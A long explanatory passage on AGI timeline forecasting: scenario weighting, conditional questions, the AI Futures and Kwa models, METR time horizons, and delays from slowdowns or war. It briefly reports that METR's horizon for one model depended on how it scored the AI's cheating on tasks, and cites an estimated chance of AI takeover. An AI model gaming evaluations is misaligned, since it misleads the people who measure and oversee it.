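| Investment in AI keeps growing fast | 60% | 40% | 0.240 |
| Growth slows | 25% | 15% | 0.038 |
| Long stagnation | 10% | 2% | 0.002 |
| Anything else | 5% | 20% | 0.010 |

The total is 29%. If she gave the four scenarios equal weights, it would be 19%. If she then split the first scenario into two and again weighted all the scenarios equally, the total would be 23%, although she had learned nothing new.

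The sum is valid only if exactly one scenario will turn out to be true. It counts some futures twice if two scenarios can happen together, such as "growth slows" and "a trade war", and omits some if the list has no "anything else" row. For the same reason, a detailed story can't be a row in the table. Its own probability is tiny, so the weight has to go to the broad class of futures it illustrates.

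A forecast that covers only one row is conditional on that row. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that they largely assume investment and improvement in AI will continue. They call a long stagnation plausible but don't develop that scenario. In the example, mistaking the first row for the overall forecast would give a figure 11 points too high.

### Conditional questions and observable triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AGI forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, and put less effort into arguing about a single date. They base this advice on a broad reading of the literature, not on a test of whether it works. Language models wrote most of the paper's first draft, which the researchers then checked and revised.

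They think officials underuse forecasts because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't help them much in judging whether their actions would change it. So they want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how expected dates would shift under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. These questions need the same careful wording as the ones about the treaty. Governments may invest more because AI is already advancing quickly, in which case the gap between the forecasts with high and low investment would overstate the effect of investment.

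The review also advises decision-makers to choose in advance which observable events would make them reconsider their assumptions. If AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research, planners would need to revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios. Different policies should depend on different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do in tests before release. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs and wages are measured, if governments have already built the programmes. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts are.

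However, Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that would automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them. Indicators also go out of date quickly. The review's list includes ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning problems, among the tasks on which leading models remain well below experts, but another chapter reports that two models had scored roughly 85% and 70% on it by February 2026.

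A trigger is more useful if forecasters also write down how they would revise their forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that half of AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. She puts AGI by 2035 at 60% if that happens and 20% if it doesn't, so her overall forecast is 32%. If 2028 ends without the trigger, she should lower her forecast to about 20%, barring other news. Someone who had planned only for the trigger happening would probably leave her forecast unchanged.

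She would also have to define "half of AI research". Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking the share of code and experiments that AI agents produce, but AI could write most of a company's code while people still chose every research question. The companies hold the best data, so the review recommends that they measure automation in a standard format that they could later share with regulators. It also proposes forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. Forecasters have no track record on AGI itself, but they could build one on the events that are supposed to lead to it.

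## Which assumptions move the dates in AI timeline models

Some forecasts of AI milestones come from simulation models, where anyone can change an assumption and see how far the date moves. One of the most detailed is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. Only some of the model's inputs are based on data. The others are intuitive guesses, so Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of its developers, each run it with their own values.

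### From time horizons to a date

The AI Futures Model starts from METR's time horizons for coding tasks, measured at 80% success instead of 50%. METR plots these horizons against each AI system's release date, but the model relates them to effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. This allows the trend to slow down if companies run short of chips, money or staff.

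The forecaster then chooses how much effective compute the next doubling of the horizon needs, and whether each later doubling needs less, the same or more. She also chooses the horizon at which an AI could replace a coding staff. Together, these choices determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Kokotajlo initially set the required horizon at three years of human work, while Lifland's median is about 130 years. Setting a high horizon is one way to account for real projects being messier than METR's tasks.

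The model then projects effective compute forward to the required amount. Growth depends on the company's computing power, its human researchers and the help they get from AI. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve, from an estimate of today's share to 100% at the Automated Coder milestone. Faster coding speeds up research, but less than proportionally, because experiments also need computing power and ideas get harder to find. Repeating the calculation with randomly drawn inputs gives a distribution of dates.

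### Whether each doubling gets easier

Let d be the factor by which the difficulty of a doubling changes from one doubling to the next. If effective compute grows at a constant rate and the first doubling takes a time T, the second takes d·T and the third d²·T. The total time for n doublings is

T · (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

or simply n·T if d is 1. A value below 1 makes the horizon grow faster than exponentially, and a value above 1 makes it grow more slowly.

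Suppose an AI has a horizon of one hour today and the first doubling takes four months. After 11 doublings, its horizon would be about one working year (2,000 hours), and after 18 it would be about 130 working years.

| Factor d | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a 130-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 27 | 34 |
| 0.92 | 30 | 39 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 72 |
| 1.08 | 67 | 150 |

The project's median for d is 0.92. At that value, requiring 130 years instead of one adds nine months, but if d is 1, it adds 28 months. The effect of each assumption depends on the other, as in the vaccine example.

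Thomas Kwa writes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that d alone can move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The later date assumes plain exponential growth (d = 1). With Kokotajlo's inputs, setting d to 1 delays the date by only five years, to 2034. Much of the difference is probably due to his lower required horizon, which leaves fewer doublings for the years when growth in computing power is likely to slow. Values of d above 1 can push the date arbitrarily far into the future.

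In the project's published sensitivity analysis, the present doubling time and the required horizon also have large effects on the date. The doubling time multiplies every figure in the table, so replacing four months with METR's longer-run estimate of seven raises 72 months to 126. How quickly AI improves at choosing experiments, a skill the developers call research taste, mainly affects the speed of progress after the Automated Coder arrives.

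The main argument for a d below 1 is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the developers add that long tasks draw on common skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, while short ones depend more on specialised knowledge. Progress on one very long task should therefore carry over to others.

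Even an AI that surpasses people might fail more often as tasks get longer, which could leave its 80% horizon finite. Lifland considers a coder sped up a hundredfold, who could make 100 attempts in the time allowed. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and she can recognise a success, she has an 87% chance of at least one. This assumes the attempts are independent, but someone who fails because she lacks a particular skill will often fail again for the same reason.

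An infinite horizon in the distant future also doesn't show that doublings are getting easier now. Lifland expects the effect to become substantial only at horizons of weeks to months, and thinks a constant d is too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. METR's trend has been steeper since 2024, which could mean that doublings are already getting easier, but Kokotajlo leans towards the explanation that companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and can't keep expanding it at that pace. Lifland discussed the growth of time horizons, and when they become infinite, again in August 2026 in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

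### titotal's critique of the earlier model

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. That model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a stricter milestone than the Automated Coder because the AI must also be much faster and cheaper than the best engineers. It gave 45% weight to the case where each doubling is 10% easier than the last (d = 0.9).

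titotal argued that METR's data could not support this choice over others. He fitted two curves to the same measurements, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched the past closely. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months. The developers agreed that many different curves fit the data, and defended theirs with the conceptual arguments above.

He also found that the model's faster-than-exponential version was strangely insensitive to its starting point. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a d of 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, wherever it starts. Cutting the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings, but the time to reach a horizon of 250 hours rises only from 29 months to 45. These figures leave out AI's help with research, which would shorten both times.

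The *Response* answers that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the present doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI improves, they must be harder for a much weaker AI, so its doubling time should be longer. By this rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 17 years for its next doubling. This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, which combines a horizon and a doubling time that nobody would expect to see together.

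The date still depends heavily on d, for which the measurements provide little guidance. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 30 months when d is 0.85 and after 56 months when d is 0.92. A plausible error in today's horizon, by contrast, barely moves the date.

The developers conceded several mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. The most important was a bug in the calculation of how much AI speeds up research. Lifland had estimated that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrived. Halfway between these points, the code used a factor of 3.06, but he had intended 1.87. When titotal extended the calculation back to earlier years, it gave factors below 1, which would mean that AI tools had slowed research down. Fixing the bug moved the median date nine months later.

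Fixing the bug, along with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the developers themselves, moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The developers call revisions of this size normal in a young field. Ordinary sensitivity analysis would not have revealed the bug's effect, because the bug was in every simulation.

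A chart that the project had shared widely was also wrong. The model hadn't produced it, and a separate bug made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. The developers point out that the chart was higher in 2025 than the model's central path, so AI systems that kept pace with the chart were ahead of the model. Even so, people who compared new results with the chart weren't testing the model's forecast, as they thought they were.

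The exchange did not resolve the main disagreement. The developers now think they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more than their original 45%, even though their new model gives later dates overall.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa set out to see whether a much simpler model would give similar dates without using time horizons. His has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It forecasts f, the share of AI research and development that AI can automate, with two equations:

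S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v · (log(C·S) − log E))

S is software efficiency, S′ is its rate of increase, and L is human labour. C is computing power, so C·S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the work, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1.

In the first equation, people work only on tasks that AI can't do. Automating half of the tasks therefore doubles the labour available for each remaining one, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The exponent α limits the benefit: at the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21, so multiplying labour per task by 100 makes research only about 2.6 times as fast.

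The exponent β measures how quickly software improvements get harder to find. Kwa's range for it runs from 0.3 to 1. After a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency, keeping the same percentage growth takes about eight times the original research effort if β is 0.3, and 1,000 times if β is 1.

The second equation converts effective compute into automation. The parameter v sets the speed, and Kwa usually discusses its inverse, 1/v, as the slowness of automation, which he puts between 1.5 and 4.2. For a simplified calculation of how much this matters, suppose AI can automate 37.5% of research in January 2026 and effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, the product of Kwa's starting rates of 5-fold for software and 2.6-fold for computing power.

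| Slowness, 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 99% automation | Date of 99% automation at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,000-fold | end of 2028 |
| 2.85 | 490,000-fold | September 2031 |
| 4.2 | 240 million-fold | May 2034 |

The full model gives a median of 2032 for 99% automation. Its slow cases are later than those in the table, partly because Kwa expects computing power to grow more slowly after 2029. He also made three deliberately conservative assumptions: horizons don't grow faster than exponentially, automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, and progress on one task can't make up for a shortage of work on another.

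In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, β and slowness (1/v) delay the date most, and the other inputs have modest effects. He finds that a slowness above 3.6 is enough by itself to delay 99% automation to 2036, while a β of 0.9 delays it only to 2034. Since his range for slowness extends to 4.2, these figures don't quite support his conclusion that both inputs would have to be high to push the date past 2036. If his triangular distribution peaks in the middle of the range, about 10% of simulations have a slowness above 3.6. With the narrower range of 2.1 to 4.2 that his colleague David Rein prefers, about 16% do.

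Kwa goes further and writes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. One wall he describes is slower growth in computing power and human labour around 2030, without new ways to improve AI. But his model uses a single path for each of these inputs instead of a range, so its sensitivity analysis doesn't test them. Lifland has said the model gives an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agrees that his overall view is less certain than the model's output.

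Kwa hopes that measurements of uplift, the extra work people get done with AI's help, will eventually give tighter estimates than time horizons do, but the measurements would need to be precise. Suppose AI could automate 20% of research at the start of 2025. If uplift was 1.6-fold a year later, AI could by then automate 37.5%, and at the same rate of movement along the logistic curve it would reach 99% in late 2031. If uplift was 1.8-fold, the share would be 44% and the date would be early 2030. Few existing studies could reliably distinguish between these two levels of uplift.

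### How much agreement between related models counts

With Lifland's inputs, the AI Futures Model gives a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and Kwa's model gives a median of 2032 for 99% automation of AI research. The medians are close, but they shouldn't match exactly because the second milestone covers more than coding, including deciding which experiments to run.

The two models aren't independent. Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and kept its general account of how automation speeds up research. His path for computing power after 2030 approximates the earlier model's, and he describes his parameter values as educated guesses drawn from other timeline models and conversations. If the shared assumptions are wrong, both dates will be wrong in the same direction.

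As with the state election forecasts, correlated errors cancel less. Averaging the dates from two equally accurate models would reduce the typical error by 29% if their errors were independent, but by only 5% with an illustrative correlation of 0.8.

The agreement is more useful as a test of the assumptions Kwa removed. Kwa's model gives a similar date without using time horizons, so a forecast of the early 2030s doesn't have to assume that horizons reach infinity in a finite time. That assumption still matters within the AI Futures Model, where setting d to 1 can delay the milestone by many years.

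A forecast from different data would provide better support. The AI Futures Project mentions one based on the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which starts at about $20 billion a year and grows 4.1-fold annually. Revenue would then reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Lowering the threshold to $10 trillion would bring the date forward by only about 20 months. This calculation doesn't use METR's tasks or equations for research, but it also assumes that rapid growth will continue, and earlier fast-growing technology industries eventually levelled off.

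### The measurements behind the trend

The horizons themselves depend on METR's choices. METR estimates them by fitting a curve to each AI's results on about 230 tasks, which shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake that had made these curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

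The correction mostly had the opposite effect on the AI Futures Model, which uses 80% horizons. The mistake had generally made these horizons too low, especially for earlier systems, so correcting it should raise the start of the trend more than the end and make recent growth look slightly slower.

METR also tried other defensible choices on Claude Opus 4.6, the AI with the longest 50% horizon in its results at the time.

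| Choice | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Use only tasks that are not public | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjust for errors in estimated task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only non-public tasks and adjust for those errors | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because improving the AI's record reduces its 50% horizon. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve fall gradually, which lowers the 80% horizon but raises the 50% one. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours.

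The drop for non-public tasks comes almost entirely from a few public research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects the result shows how much a few tasks can matter. The adjustment for task lengths is especially uncertain because it estimates the effect of removing error by extrapolating from the effect of adding it. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results, and its confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction.

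These changes affect a timeline forecast much more if they apply only to the latest AI than if they affect every AI's horizon equally. Reducing all horizons by the same proportion, such as from 12 hours to 7, removes about three quarters of a doubling, which delays the forecast by about three months if each doubling takes four. Suppose instead that the measured horizon grows eightfold in a year, which is three doublings of four months each, but the final measurement should be 40% lower. There were then only about 2.3 doublings, and each took about 5.3 months. At that constant rate, another 18 doublings would take 95 months instead of 72. A trend fitted to many AI systems would move less, though the newest ones still strongly influence estimates of recent growth.

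In June 2026, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the AI's cheating. The lowest and highest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at the recent rate. The two higher figures are also far above the 30-hour limit of the tasks that METR described in March, so they depend on how the curve is extrapolated beyond those tasks. Choosing a scoring rule requires a judgement about what the horizon should measure. Someone interested in useful work might count a cheat as a failure, while someone interested in raw ability might want to know whether the AI could have solved the task honestly.

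### Adjusting for what the model leaves out

Lifland adjusts the output of the AI Futures Model to get his own forecast. With his inputs, the model's median for the Automated Coder is late 2030, but he moves it to mid-2032, mainly because the model may contain undiscovered mistakes and AI companies may run short of useful training data. The model assumes that data improve in proportion to software, which could be too optimistic if synthetic data prove hard to rely on. He also moves the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

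He had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model, moving its median from December 2028 to 2030, and was later glad that he had. No superhuman coder has arrived to show which date is more accurate, so his satisfaction mostly reflects that his adjusted date is closer to the newer model's prediction. The bugs that titotal and Johnson found support allowing for mistakes in a complicated model, but they don't show that mistakes always make forecasts too early. The *Response* mentions another timeline model, by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which correcting some key inputs would make the median earlier, moving it from about 2040 to about 2030.

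Kokotajlo instead kept the model's median but widened the distribution in both directions, to a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be none in 2050. He gave more weight to earlier dates because of his intuition and some private information, and to later dates because he was cautious about the model. He said he expected to move towards somewhat shorter timelines after reviewing more information, which is hard to reconcile with conservation of expected evidence.

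Adjustments like these are assumptions too, though they don't appear in the model's sensitivity analysis. Lifland's adds about a year and a half, more than the effect of the most serious bug. Comparing two people's adjustments as well as their inputs therefore helps explain why they disagree.

### New evidence and changed assumptions

When a forecast moves, readers may assume that the world has surprised the forecaster. Much of the movement in the AI Futures Project's dates has come from changes to its models. With median inputs and faster-than-exponential growth, the *AI 2027* model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, while the December 2025 model put it in December 2031. The developers divide the delay of roughly five years as follows:

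| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can do all coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Allowing for the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

They attribute only 0.6 years to measured 80% horizons growing more slowly than they predicted. That is about an eighth of the total, though new evidence may also have influenced their projections of computing power and staff. Part of the two-year item comes from correcting a conceptual mistake in the earlier model, which assumed that software improvements would not get harder to find. Under that assumption, a lasting doubling of research speed would double the rate of progress forever.

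Measurements and assumptions are sometimes harder to separate. When Kokotajlo tried plain exponential growth, his date moved to 2034. Using the recent doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030. That doubling time is measured, but using it for the rest of the forecast assumes that the speedup will last, and Kokotajlo expected growth to slow again.

In 2026 he also reduced the horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. Even if recent AI systems prompted this change, it is a change of assumption, because no measurement shows what horizon an AI would need to replace a coding staff. In the one-hour example, the change removes about 1.6 doublings. This makes the date six months earlier if each doubling takes four months, but only two or three months earlier if d is 0.92.

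Such revisions are easier to interpret if the forecaster first runs the old model on the new data and publishes that date, then changes the assumptions and reports the rest of the movement separately. It also helps to say in advance which results would change the forecast. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that it would be evidence for shorter timelines if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and evidence for longer ones if it at most doubled. He wrote that continued growth in time horizons would be another reason to shorten them. He also wanted reliable measurements of coding uplift so that he could re-estimate the model's inputs or even rebuild the model around uplift.

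## AI capability dates that depend on one event

Most forecast dates for AI milestones assume something about the wider world, such as that governments won't intervene or that factories will keep delivering chips. The assumption usually appears in the wording of the question or in a note on method, and people who quote the date tend to leave it out. A reader who also has the chance that the assumption holds and the forecast if it doesn't can use the law of total probability to calculate an unconditional forecast.

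### Dates that assume AGI arrives

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its expert panel from April and May 2026. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expect this to happen, if it does. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

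The median expert put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 80% and, assuming it arrives by then, expected it in 2050. The summary "experts expect AGI by 2050" omits the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100. Because of that chance, the overall probability of AGI by any earlier date is 0.8 times the probability conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
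|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the year in which the last column reaches 50%. In that year the conditional forecast is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between those values puts the overall median at 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and their median year if it does was 2047, so their overall chance of AGI by 2047 is about 40%. A forecaster who gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving this century would have no overall median before 2100, however early her conditional median was.

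Multiplying the two medians only approximates the median overall chance, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 90%, 30% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 86%, 24% and 25%, with a median of 25%. The product would be exact if experts who thought AGI more likely always expected it sooner as well. A tendency in that direction is plausible, but the published medians aren't enough to confirm it.

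The table also describes a typical expert, not the panel's combined view. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If that holds for this question, a distribution that pools all the experts has twice the variance of a typical expert's, so it is about 1.4 times as wide.

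The correction from 2050 to about 2057 is smaller than some other effects. Sarma and colleagues note that framing a question differently can shift experts' dates by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition of AGI. But the direction of the correction is certain, and anyone can make it with the published numbers.

### Dates that assume nobody slows down

The panel's question doesn't exclude wars, regulation or voluntary pauses, so its answers should already allow for them. By contrast, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) state in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that from August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasts are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. They consider this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. The project admits that it was unclear about this before. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed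 for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Part of any difference between the project's earlier and later dates may therefore come from a change in the question.

The project's earlier *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind *AI 2027*, had similar conditions. It assumed no large-scale catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no government or self-imposed slowdown, and no significant supply chain disruption.

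To turn a conditional forecast into an overall one, a reader also needs the probability that the condition holds and a forecast for the case where it doesn't. Suppose a milestone has a 55% chance of arriving by a given year if nobody slows AI down and a 20% chance if somebody does, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall forecast is 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 20% = 44.5%.

| Chance of a slowdown | Overall forecast |
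|---|---|
| 0% | 55% |
| 10% | 51.5% |
| 30% | 44.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 70% | 30.5% |

Each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of a slowdown lowers the forecast by 3.5 points. If the chance of a slowdown is above about 14%, the chance of reaching the milestone by the given year is below 50%.

The law of total probability requires a forecast for the worlds in which nobody chooses to slow AI down. The condition "as fast as is technically feasible" gives a different forecast, because it rules out a slowdown whatever the circumstances, as a lottery that blocks the treaty would. Governments and companies are more likely to slow AI down when it is advancing alarmingly fast, so the worlds in which nobody does will tend to be ones where progress was difficult anyway.

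Suppose that rapid progress is equally likely to be technically easy or hard:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slowdown | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of the milestone without one | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of the milestone with one | 23% | 5% |

If nobody slowed down, the milestone would have a 90% chance in the easy case and a 20% chance in the hard case. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 55%. The overall chance of a slowdown is 30%, and the milestone has a 20% chance if one happens. A simple mixture of these numbers gives 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 20% = 44.5%. But a slowdown is more likely in the easy case, which makes up only 25 of the 70 percentage points of probability without a slowdown. The forecast without a slowdown is then (0.25 × 90% + 0.45 × 20%) / 0.70 = 45%, and the overall forecast is 0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 20% = 37.5%, seven points below the simple mixture. Someone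 who converts a "technically feasible" forecast by the simple method will usually get a date that is still too early.

A forecast can also depend on a measured rate of progress. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that AI progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of that pace. Kokotajlo added that 60% would mean early 2028. Both dates are consistent with dividing the scenario's roughly 20 months from publication to the milestone by the relative pace. This calculation assumes a steady pace, so it doesn't cover a halt in progress.

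Risk estimates can depend on the same condition as dates. In his Hinton Lectures (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, so his overall estimate should be lower, but he thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

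### Slower computing, a war and a treaty

Computing power has grown roughly exponentially alongside AI capabilities, and it may not keep doing so. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model to estimate how much a slowdown would delay METR's time horizons. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A, and that efficiency improves according to

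A′ ∝ A^(1 − β) · E^λ

where A′ is its rate of improvement, E is the computing power spent on experiments, β again measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures the returns to more experiments. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of A depends on E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast as E, because only then does that ratio stay constant. Both factors behind the horizon therefore grow in proportion to computing power. If a given percentage increase in effective compute always raises the horizon by the same percentage, the horizon's growth is proportional too, and halving the growth of computing power turns a doubling time of seven months into 14.

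Whitfill and his co-authors then used OpenAI's own projection of its spending up to 2030, in which computing power keeps growing at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under this projection, AI reaches a horizon of one month with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. With 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because the milestone was already due later and more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period. If growth halved at the start of 2028, for example, a milestone due one year after that would slip by one year, and one due five years after would slip by five.

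The evidence for the model is modest. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which were trained with nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after an adjustment for inefficient training. But the line levelled off somewhat at the top, and they don't consider the result decisive. They also assume that researchers, human or AI, never become the main source of progress. If AI could speed up algorithmic research without much extra computing power, the delays would be shorter.

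Newer measurements have already changed the size of the delay. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. A working month is about 170 hours, nearly four doublings more. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins, and the four-year delay would disappear. More distant milestones could still slip by years. If horizon growth has sped up without a matching rise in computing power, the two are less closely proportional than the model assumes.

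A forecast may already include the slowdown. Kwa's model at METR has the growth of computing power slowing after 2029, to 1.25-fold a year by 2058, so adding the delays from Whitfill's model to Kwa's forecast of 2032 would count much of the slowdown twice.

A war over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of advanced chips much more abruptly. Insurance Journal (2026) reports an estimate that a war between the United States and China would cut American GDP by 6.6% and Chinese GDP by 11% in its first year. The war would severely restrict access to the chips that AI data centres need, and could also crash the stock markets, where investors are betting on AI. The estimate doesn't cover how far AI capability dates would move. Informal guesses, with no published model behind them, range from a delay of a few years, while chip designers move their orders to factories elsewhere, to a setback of a decade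 or more for the chip industry.

Under the proportional model, if a war stopped the growth of computing power for three years and growth then resumed at its old rate, every later milestone would come about three years later. If the war instead halved the growth rate permanently, distant milestones would be delayed by more than three years and close ones by less. A short war followed by lasting under-investment would cause both kinds of delay.

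*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China and the United States might fight over Taiwan before either takes AGI very seriously, whereas most AI forecasts assume that any such conflict would be largely about AI. A war unrelated to AI is no more likely in worlds where AI progress is easy, so the simple mixture works. If the chance of war by the given year is 10%, and a milestone has a 55% chance without war and a 25% chance with it, the overall forecast is 52%. If fast AI progress would cause the war, the simple mixture is too high, for the same reason as with slowdowns.

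The best-known figure for an agreed pause is ten years, from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The main part of the plan, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), is a joint system for regulating AI. The scenario assumes that the United States makes only good choices and that other countries behave as they naturally would, including by trying to thwart it. The project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, so the ten years are a goal and can't serve as the expected delay from a real treaty, which might be weaker or collapse.

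| Condition | Delay | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows more slowly from about 2028 | 4 years to a one-month horizon at 50% reliability, 7 years at 80% | Model run |
| The horizon's doubling time is twice as long from 2025 | 4.8 years to a one-month horizon | Arithmetic on a trend |
| A war over Taiwan | A few years or more | Informal judgment |
| A treaty like Plan A | 10 years to superintelligence | Chosen by the scenario's authors |

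The second row comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's horizons.

### When the date passes without the event

Time itself supplies a condition that every dated forecast will face. If F(t) is the chance that the event happens by date t, and an earlier date s passes without it, the forecast becomes

(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 70% chance by the end of 2035. If 2028 begins without AGI, her chance of AGI by the end of 2035 becomes (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 57%. Staying at 70% would still count the years that have passed. Dropping to 40%, her original chance for 2028–2035, would be too low because the 30 points from the earlier years must be spread over all the outcomes that are still possible.

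A forecast's median date can move later by much more time than has passed. In June 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, these numbers imply a 33% chance by 2034 and 67% by 2045. The median then moves from 2034 to about 2039 or 2040, a shift of more than five years after only a year and a half. This shift is consistent with the original forecast, because that forecast gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive in that time.

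The formula is complete only if the original distribution covers all of the forecaster's doubts. That distribution often comes from a single model, which she suspects might be wrong in ways it doesn't represent. Suppose she has 80% confidence in the model that gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 70% chance by 2035. She puts the other 20% on the possibility that the model is missing something important, in which case the chances are 5% and 25%. Her overall forecasts are then 25% by 2027 and 61% by 2035. If 2027 passes without AGI, the formula gives a (0.61 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 48% chance by 2035, compared with 57% from the model alone.

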